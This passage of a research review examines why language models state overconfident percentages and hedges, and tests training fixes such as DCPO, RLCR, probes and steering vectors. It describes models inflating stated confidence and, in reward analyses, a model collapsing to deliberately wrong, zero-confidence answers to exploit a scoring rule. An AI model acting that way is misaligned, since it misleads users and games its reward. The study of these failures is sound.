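| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
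| Average | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training worsened the calibration of both token probabilities and stated percentages in all six models. In each family, the larger model's token probabilities worsened less. But the pretrained models' stated percentages were already much less well calibrated than their token probabilities, so most of the good calibration lost in post-training was in the token probabilities, which users never see. A pretrained model has learned how people write percentages, but its training didn't reward it for matching those percentages to its own accuracy.

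The stated percentages look especially bad because the researchers asked about every option separately, so three quarters of the answers under review were wrong. A model that stated 86% for every answer would have an ECE of 0.61, which is the average for the assistants. Token probabilities across the four options must add up to 100%, which limits how wrong they can be, but separately stated percentages have no such limit. The table is therefore better for comparing each signal before and after assistant training than for comparing the two signals with each other.

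Damage to a model's token probabilities doesn't necessarily carry over to the confidence it states. In a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, the models whose stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities had gone through RLHF. A developer could also correct the token probabilities with a temperature adjustment and still have an assistant that says "95%" about nearly everything. To explain that habit, we need to look at what post-training rewards.

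### Reward models that prefer high numbers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence affects the ratings of reward models, which score replies in RLHF. They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and added confidence scores on a scale of 0 to 10. When two copies of the same reply differed only in confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a high score (7 to 10) above the copy with a low score (0 to 3), even if the reply was the worse one of its pair. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models rated the worse reply above the better one much more often than they did without confidence scores.

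The researchers also compared two models before and after preference tuning. On a test of common sense, the models gave a range of confidence scores before tuning and mostly high ones afterward. This is evidence of harm to stated confidence, which is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF did little further harm to token probabilities.

Bias in reward models is a plausible cause of this overconfidence, but probably not the only one. In the researchers' own experiments, ordinary RLHF made calibration worse even though none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model would have had few scores to favor. It may have rewarded a confident manner more generally, which then carried over to the scores, but the experiment tested only scores.

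Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. One retrains the reward model on pairs with confidence scores attached, so that it prefers a high score on the better reply and a low score on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training algorithm uses it. The algorithm removes the confidence score from the reply, gets a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

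$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.4. A reply worth 1.0 earns 1.48 if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.52 if it states 10%. A reply worth −0.2 earns −0.68 at 90% and 0.28 at 10%. The model does best by being confident about good replies and doubtful about bad ones.

On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both fixes gave lower ECE and better discrimination than ordinary RLHF, with similar or higher accuracy. In one case, retraining the reward model cut ECE by 6.4 points on math word problems and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither fix needs an answer key, because the reward model's scores determine which replies count as good. But a persuasive wrong answer could still earn a reward for high confidence.

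The formula also has a weakness for teaching probabilities. The reward changes linearly with $s$, so a model does best by stating 100% when it predicts an above-average reply and 0% when it predicts a below-average one. Stating 70% is never the best choice. The fix improves on a bias toward high numbers because it teaches the direction in which confidence should move, but rewarding the right level would require a proper scoring rule.

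### More confidence in an answer marked as the model's own

The chat template introduces another bias, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. They showed models a question and an answer, with the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and asked how confident the models were that it was correct. On MMLU, the six models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was about 27 points when the models chose from verbal ratings between "very low" and "very high", though the paper's summary gives it as "up to 26%".

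The bias in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. The bias also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, stated percentages 11 points higher for answers in its own turn.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would predict the opposite. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. However, the models had not produced these answers. The researchers had placed each of the four options, including the wrong ones, in the assistant's turn, so the experiment shows the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own. The prompts for stated percentages also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. Small changes in wording can shift stated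 confidence a good deal, so this may account for some of the gap.

The finding suggests an easy remedy, which is to put the assistant's answer in the user's message before asking about confidence. A person can do this by pasting the question and answer into a new chat. In the study, this made calibration close to that of the pretrained models, and sometimes better, but did not remove the overconfidence. Only one of the four options in each question was right, so the confidences stated for them should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

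### Training on answers that a program can check

RLVR does not involve human preferences, so a reward model's bias toward high stated confidence can't affect it, but it can still encourage overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it expresses.

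That reward treats uncertainty very differently from the penalty used in pretraining. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, with a 60% chance that A is right and a 40% chance that B is. If the model gives A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.6x+0.4(1-x)=0.4+0.2x$$

The reward is highest at $x=1$, so the model learns to always answer A. The pretraining penalty would have been lowest at $x=0.6$. When several responses are correct, a model could earn just as much by dividing its probability among them, so Ma and colleagues go too far in claiming that the best possible policy always puts all its probability on a single response. Either way, the reward does not train the model to keep its probabilities in line with its chance of being right.

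The measurements fit this explanation, with some complications. On one set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% during training. The table gives averages over five sets of problems.

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
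| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both signals. The model became more confident, but its accuracy rose by more. Ma and colleagues point out that ECE can fall just because a model gets more answers right, so they also report a measure that covers only the confidence levels at which the model is overconfident. For token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which is their main evidence that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. But 0.362 is higher than the ECE of 0.248, which is impossible under the formula they give, so they must have calculated the measure some other way. For stated confidence, the measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

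The damage to discrimination is clearer. After RLVR, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532, barely better than chance, so it gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to check. The model's token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its stated confidence did not reflect that information.

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a reward for calibration conflicts with the reward for accuracy, and that each interferes with the other when both are part of the same training signal. A model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more likely also raises its confidence. But an overconfident model has to become less confident to be calibrated.

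Their fix, called DCPO, separates the two. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, and then a confidence score. DCPO trains the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness, and the confidence tokens only on the accuracy of the score. The target for the score combines whether this attempt was right with the share of all attempts at the problem that were right. If six of eight attempts succeed and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 87.5% for a successful attempt and 37.5% for a failed one. The group's success rate makes the target less erratic, and the individual result teaches the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

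DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while the model trained with ordinary RLVR reached 57.4% accuracy and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.372. When the researchers instead trained both parts on a combined signal, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. On programming problems, DCPO matched the average accuracy of ordinary RLVR and cut average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

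These results all come from one small model, run in a mode that does not reason at length before answering. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers commonly train with RLVR, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models at predicting how long people would live. Both findings can be true, because one study follows a single model through training and the other compares finished products that differ in many ways. Long reasoning may help a model detect its own uncertainty and so offset some of the harm that RLVR does. The evidence so far does not show that RLVR makes the stated confidence of large reasoning models worse.

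### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on tests, so how those tests are scored matters too. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with errors. This kind of scoring favors models that guess over models that admit doubt.

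Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

The remedy they propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is

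$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper prints 2 by mistake.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain and score 0. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it.

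| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues tested these thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Stating the penalty is not enough if a model's confidence estimates are inaccurate.

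The experiment also showed how scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped the other three models.

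This is good evidence that common tests give developers the wrong incentive. It is weaker evidence that the tests made any particular model overconfident, because none of these studies compared a model trained for accuracy with one trained for threshold scores. Threshold scoring also measures only whether a model answers or abstains, so a model could pass by abstaining at the right times and still state 99% confidence in every answer it gave. Chatbot users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so an assistant would still have to judge the stakes itself.

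### How much of the damage is permanent?

The harm to token probabilities is well established, since it appears in Anthropic's early models, in GPT-4 and in all six pairs of recent open models. The evidence that post-training inflates stated confidence is also good, but it comes mainly from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading assistants because their developers don't release the pretrained versions. Some of those assistants, such as Claude Opus 4.6, state fairly accurate percentages on some tests, so post-training does not have to produce the near-constant high confidence seen in the small models.

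Researchers still disagree about how much each training stage contributes to the damage. Instruction tuning, preference tuning and RLVR can each cause some of it, and no study has tracked both token probabilities and stated confidence through all three stages in a large model.

Much of the damage looks reversible, at least on questions with checkable answers. Adjusting the temperature can restore the calibration of token probabilities, moving an answer into the user's turn can lower stated confidence, and DCPO can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence without making its answers less accurate. The first two methods require no retraining, but ordinary users can apply only the second.

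## Can training make a stated confidence score match accuracy?

Training can bring stated percentages close to accuracy, at least in small models that answer short questions with checkable answers. Researchers mainly do this either by changing the reward in reinforcement learning so that a model earns more for an accurate percentage, or by finding a better estimate of accuracy in the model's internal activity and getting the model to state that instead. Both methods have cut calibration error severalfold, often with little loss of accuracy. But changing the reward sometimes barely changes the percentages, and the internal estimates miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

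### Rewarding accurate percentages

Ordinary RLVR rewards only correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question and gives an answer. It then writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets $z$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

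$$R = z-(s-z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score for that one answer. A right answer scores 1 at 100% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer scores -0.25 at 50% confidence and -1 at 100%.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, it earns 0.91 when it is right and loses 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. If it states 100%, it averages only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. For an answer with a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

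$$q^2-(s-q)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $s=q$, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then $q^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone wouldn't favor correct answers, because a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Under RLCR, that answer gets no reward, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given at 30% confidence, gets 0.09 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence and its accuracy fell to zero.

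Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With the logarithmic score, which is the penalty used in pretraining, the expected reward for an honest model would be

$$q+q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so the model would do better by getting all its harder questions wrong on purpose. The Brier score avoids this because it is bounded. The penalty on a right answer never exceeds the penalty on a wrong one at the same confidence by more than 1 point, which is what a right answer earns. With the logarithmic score, that difference grows without limit as $s$ approaches 0.

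Damani and colleagues compared training with the logarithmic score and the Brier score on a toy task, in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier score kept giving valid answers and was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. On a realistic set of questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version, so the risk of collapse depends on the task.

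### How well RLCR works

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of these questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 math problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) on the same data.

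| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Math | Three math datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Math | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and on one group of datasets not used in training it was more accurate than RLVR. Average calibration improved everywhere, but an ECE above 0.2 on datasets not used in training is still poor. Calibration also failed on some individual datasets despite the better averages. On CommonsenseQA, an easy test, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA got 91.3% right but had an ECE of 0.30, so its stated confidence must have been far too low. The RLVR model's ECE was 0.09, because its near-constant high confidence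 happened to match the high accuracy on this test.

Discrimination improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69. The confidence scores would give a user some help in deciding which answers to check, but many wrong answers would still have higher scores than right ones.

Most of the gain came from the reward. The RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but asking it to analyze its uncertainty first only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. Skipping the analysis cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

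RLCR also reduced ECE on HotpotQA for OLMo-2-7B, from 0.38 to 0.09. The reduction was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 to 0.23.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with the same reward, written as $2s-s^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one, since $1-(1-s)^2=2s-s^2$. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with that accuracy could get a low ECE by always stating about 36%, but its Brier score would be 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166 (lower is better), so its percentages carried information about individual answers.

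Guo and colleagues also used these percentages in a program that let the model look up evidence and answer again when its confidence was low. The trained model searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right. The untrained model, prompted to state its confidence in the same way, searched on 13% and got 21.8% right.

A percentage at the end of a reply comes too late to change the reasoning, so the team also trained a version that writes a marker as soon as it is unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore earns more points on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%, but about four in ten still had none. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though some of that gain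 may come from better formatting, because the share of replies with the final answer on the required line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### Why the training can stall

Reinforcement learning can reward a percentage only if the model sometimes states it. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with an RLCR-style reward. In their longest run (437 steps), average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. They tuned these runs only lightly, so a more careful attempt might have worked.

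*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* offers an explanation. Before this kind of training, three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. The researchers treat each possible percentage as an action that the model takes with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the average reward for stating percentage $i$, and $J$ is the average over everything the model states, the push that training gives to that percentage is

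$$\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

Training's push toward a percentage is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 99 replies out of 100, and 30% in the other one, on questions it gets right 30% of the time. Stating 30% has a much better expected Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.63, but the push toward it is only about 0.004. If the model stated the two percentages equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

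Other experiments suggest that training usually makes some progress despite this. The same researchers found that RLCR cut Qwen3-8B's average ECE on eight math tests to 0.145, compared with 0.315 for ordinary RLVR, and raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82. However, the model's confidence still responded too little to difficulty. Accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier math test and a harder one, while average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. A concentrated starting point therefore explains incomplete improvement better than it explains total failure, and the stalled runs on Qwen3-14B may have had other causes as well.

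The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The researchers collect 50 attempts at each question and replace the confidence stated in each attempt with a target that, like DCPO's, combines that attempt's result with the share of the 50 that succeeded. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it learns to express doubt without imitating bad solutions.

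With CalibSFT first, RLCR's ECE on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on the math tests, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general tests outside the training subject. Accuracy rose by nearly 2 points on both sets of tests. CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, including DCPO, and it helped RLCR on a smaller model, Gemma4-E2B. Used alone, the supervised stage cut calibration error substantially but worsened discrimination on the general tests, lowering AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

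### What calibration training does to accuracy

In theory, RLCR's penalty should not reduce accuracy, because the best policy is still to give the answer most likely to be right. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach that policy. Ma and colleagues argue that the rewards for accuracy and calibration interfere with each other during training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that the loss of accuracy varied a lot between models. The table gives their averages over six math tests, after training on math problems.

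| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

RLCR reduced the Llama model's ECE from 0.35 to 0.29, but accuracy fell by more than 7 points, which is a large loss for that improvement. With RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, the model lost less than 3 points of accuracy and was better calibrated.

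In RL-ARC, the model reports its confidence in the answer, $s$, and its confidence in the reasoning that led there, $r$. The method subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty is $\lambda_1(s-r)^2$ when the answer is right and $\lambda_2r^2$ when it is wrong, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the penalty's strength. The aim is for the model to be highly confident in an answer only when it is also highly confident in the reasoning behind it.

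With the extra penalty, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer's percentage. If both $\lambda$ values were 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 58%. Smaller values would produce a smaller bias. Some of RL-ARC's advantage may therefore come from lowering percentages in general, which helps an overconfident model but would hurt a well-calibrated one. The math tests give mixed evidence on this. RL-ARC raised discrimination (AUROC) from 0.76 to 0.83 on Qwen3-8B, which a uniform reduction couldn't do, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 on Qwen2.5-7B.

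Outside math, accuracy lost to calibration is harder to separate from accuracy lost to reinforcement learning itself. The Llama model got 46.0% of general questions right before training and 40.5% after training with the ordinary reward, RLVR. With the calibration rewards, it got 42.1% (RLCR) and 43.3% (RL-ARC), so they preserved more of its general ability.

Supervised training can lower accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on 500 worked examples before RLCR on math, its accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this warm-up. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, two supervised methods reduced the share of exactly right answers from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%, while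 reinforcement learning raised it to 27.4%.

### An accuracy signal inside the model

The other approach starts from evidence that models contain better information about their own accuracy than they state. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict, for example, whether the model will answer correctly. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

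Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. They compared the directions $a$ and $b$ of the two probes by their cosine similarity:

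$$\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which suggests that the percentage a model states depends on something largely separate from its internal accuracy signal.

The separation is less clear when measured in other ways. Miao and Ungar also computed one direction from the average difference in activations between high- and low-confidence replies, and another from the average difference between questions with high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for confidence and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning about a problem contaminates the model's confidence, but their joint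 prompt told the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, so it had not yet done the reasoning when it gave the rating. The result is better evidence that the wording of the request matters than that reasoning does harm. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, having the model write an analysis before giving a percentage improved calibration.

The researchers then changed the model's stated confidence directly. For each question, they collected activations from prompts that led the model to state high or low confidence, and used the average difference between the two as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations as it writes changes the percentage it states. On math problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. Steering vectors from pretrained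 models also worked on their assistant versions, so post-training had not removed the ability to control stated confidence this way.

Researchers used an accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model's stated confidence toward it. On math problems, expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

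These figures are for the average of 50 stated percentages per question, so a single reply would be less reliable. The model also rates its confidence separately from solving the problem, so the percentage describes the question and not the particular answer a user receives. A developer who already had the probe's estimate could just display it next to the reply. The experiment is most useful as evidence that the poor calibration of stated confidence isn't simply due to a lack of information.

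### Training a model to state what a probe finds

Xi and colleagues remove the need for a probe once the model is in use. Their probe uses the model's activations after it finishes reasoning but before it answers. They fitted the probe on 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. On new TriviaQA questions, the confidence stated by Qwen3-14B had an expected calibration error of 0.178, while the probe's was 0.015. On EntityQuestions, another factual question set, the figures were 0.529 and 0.014.

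They then turned the probe's scores into training data:

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, reasoning aloud and stating a confidence.
2. The probe scores each reply, and its score replaces every confidence number in the text.
3. A second model checks that the wording still fits the new number, and the researchers discard replies where it doesn't.
4. They train the pretrained version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

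One reply said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66%, so the researchers lowered the stated confidence to 66%. They left the wrong answer in place because the method aims only to teach the model to report its uncertainty.

For Qwen3-14B, training cut ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across three other factual datasets. AUROC on those three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Ministral-3-8B improved by similar amounts. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but it rose just as much when training kept the original percentages. That gain came from starting with the pretrained model, and the new percentages did not harm accuracy. A variant that gave every reply to a question the same average score lowered ECE on the other three datasets slightly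 further, to 0.099.

Training on the model's actual success rate on each question produced a worse model than training on the probe's score, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other datasets, even though the success rate was the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report what is present in its own activations, but that a success rate also depends on factors the activations don't reflect, which the model can only memorize question by question. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

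A probe may not be essential, though. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final percentage on a version of the Brier score, came close in the same comparison. It had a slightly higher ECE on the other datasets, at 0.125, but a better Brier score. It was less consistent, however. When the model also mentioned a confidence while reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of replies with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% with the probe-based method.

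The probe is much better at identifying which questions a model can answer than which of its answers are right. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 65% of the time. Trained models have the same limitation, and it is most serious for stable misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, its average stated confidence fell from 89% before training to 69% afterward. Despite this improvement, a user who saw 69% would still think the answer was probably right.

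### From small models to assistants

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues went up to 14 billion, and they note that they haven't tested their method on larger models or closed ones. The tasks were nearly all math problems or short factual questions. These studies don't show whether the training would affect how well a model writes, codes or holds a conversation.

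Cost is unlikely to stop a developer from trying calibration training. The CalibSFT experiments ran on a single machine with eight processors, and developers already have access to the activations that a probe requires. A large assistant can state useful percentages in some settings, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on ConfidenceBench, but that result doesn't show whether calibration training was responsible.

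## Do hedging words reflect the model's own uncertainty, and can they be made to?

Hedges are usually a poor guide to how consistent a model's answers are. Without special instructions, models tend to state an answer flatly even when they would give a different one on the next attempt. Prompting them to hedge helps a little, and training helps more. After training, two models with 8 billion parameters matched their wording to their consistency better than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But this training mainly teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

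### How researchers measure faithfulness

The usual measure of faithfulness comes from a 2024 study by Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva. It is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *MetaFaith* for a broad survey of models. They had each model answer a question, then answer it 20 more times. A second model, the judge, compared each claim in the first answer with the other 20 answers, scoring a contradiction as 1, agreement as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the average score. The judge also rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1.

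Suppose a model names the director of a film, and 8 of 20 further answers to the same question name someone else. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. A flat assertion has a decisiveness of about 1, which is 0.4 too high. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale taken from research on how people read hedging words. On that scale, "likely" means roughly 55% to 70%, so the gap for "It is likely that" is about 0. Too much doubt also lowers the score. "Almost impossible" means about 15%, which would be 0.45 too low.

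The decisiveness ratings are only moderately accurate. Liu, Yona and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the judge's ratings and people's ratings of the same hedges in short answers, and 0.68 on 800 longer texts. That is probably good enough to compare models over thousands of replies, but too rough to assess a single reply.

### Scoring a whole model

Averaging faithfulness over all replies would favor models that rarely change their answers, because such a model could state everything without hedging and still score well. The 2024 study therefore used a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts replies into ten equal ranges of intrinsic confidence, averages faithfulness within each range, and then averages the ten results with equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.05 in the lowest range and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall score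 of 0.5.

Researchers generally treat 0.5 as the score for wording that carries no information, but the formula doesn't support this. If a model expresses the same decisiveness $d$ in every answer, and its intrinsic confidence covers the whole scale, its score is

$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

The score is 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain ($d=1$), but 0.75 for one that always sounds half sure ($d=0.5$). A model that chose its hedges at random, evenly from 0 to 1, would score about 0.67. So a score of 0.7 doesn't show that a model hedges its stable answers differently from its unstable ones.

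Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, point out a different flaw. Some models never have an intrinsic confidence below, say, 0.6, which leaves six of the ten ranges empty. If each empty range counts as 0.5, even a perfectly faithful model scores only (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.7. Their revised score, cMFG*, sorts the replies by intrinsic confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. It then weights each group's average faithfulness $f_j$ by $w_j$, the width of the confidence range that the group covers:

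$$\text{cMFG*}=\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With the revision, the perfectly faithful model scores 1. The revision can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.54 to 0.70 and overtakes Gemini 3 Flash, which rises from 0.59 to 0.66. However, a model that always hedged at the middle of its confidence range would still score at least 0.75.

### Models that rarely hedge

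Liu, Yona and colleagues measured how faithfully 16 models' wording reflected their own uncertainty on ten datasets, which included trivia, science, mathematics and questions with no answer. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average faithfulness (cMFG) scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. They often gave no sign of doubt, even when their answers varied widely. When the researchers asked for uncertainty and used whichever prompt worked best on each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. No single wording of the prompt worked best for every model.

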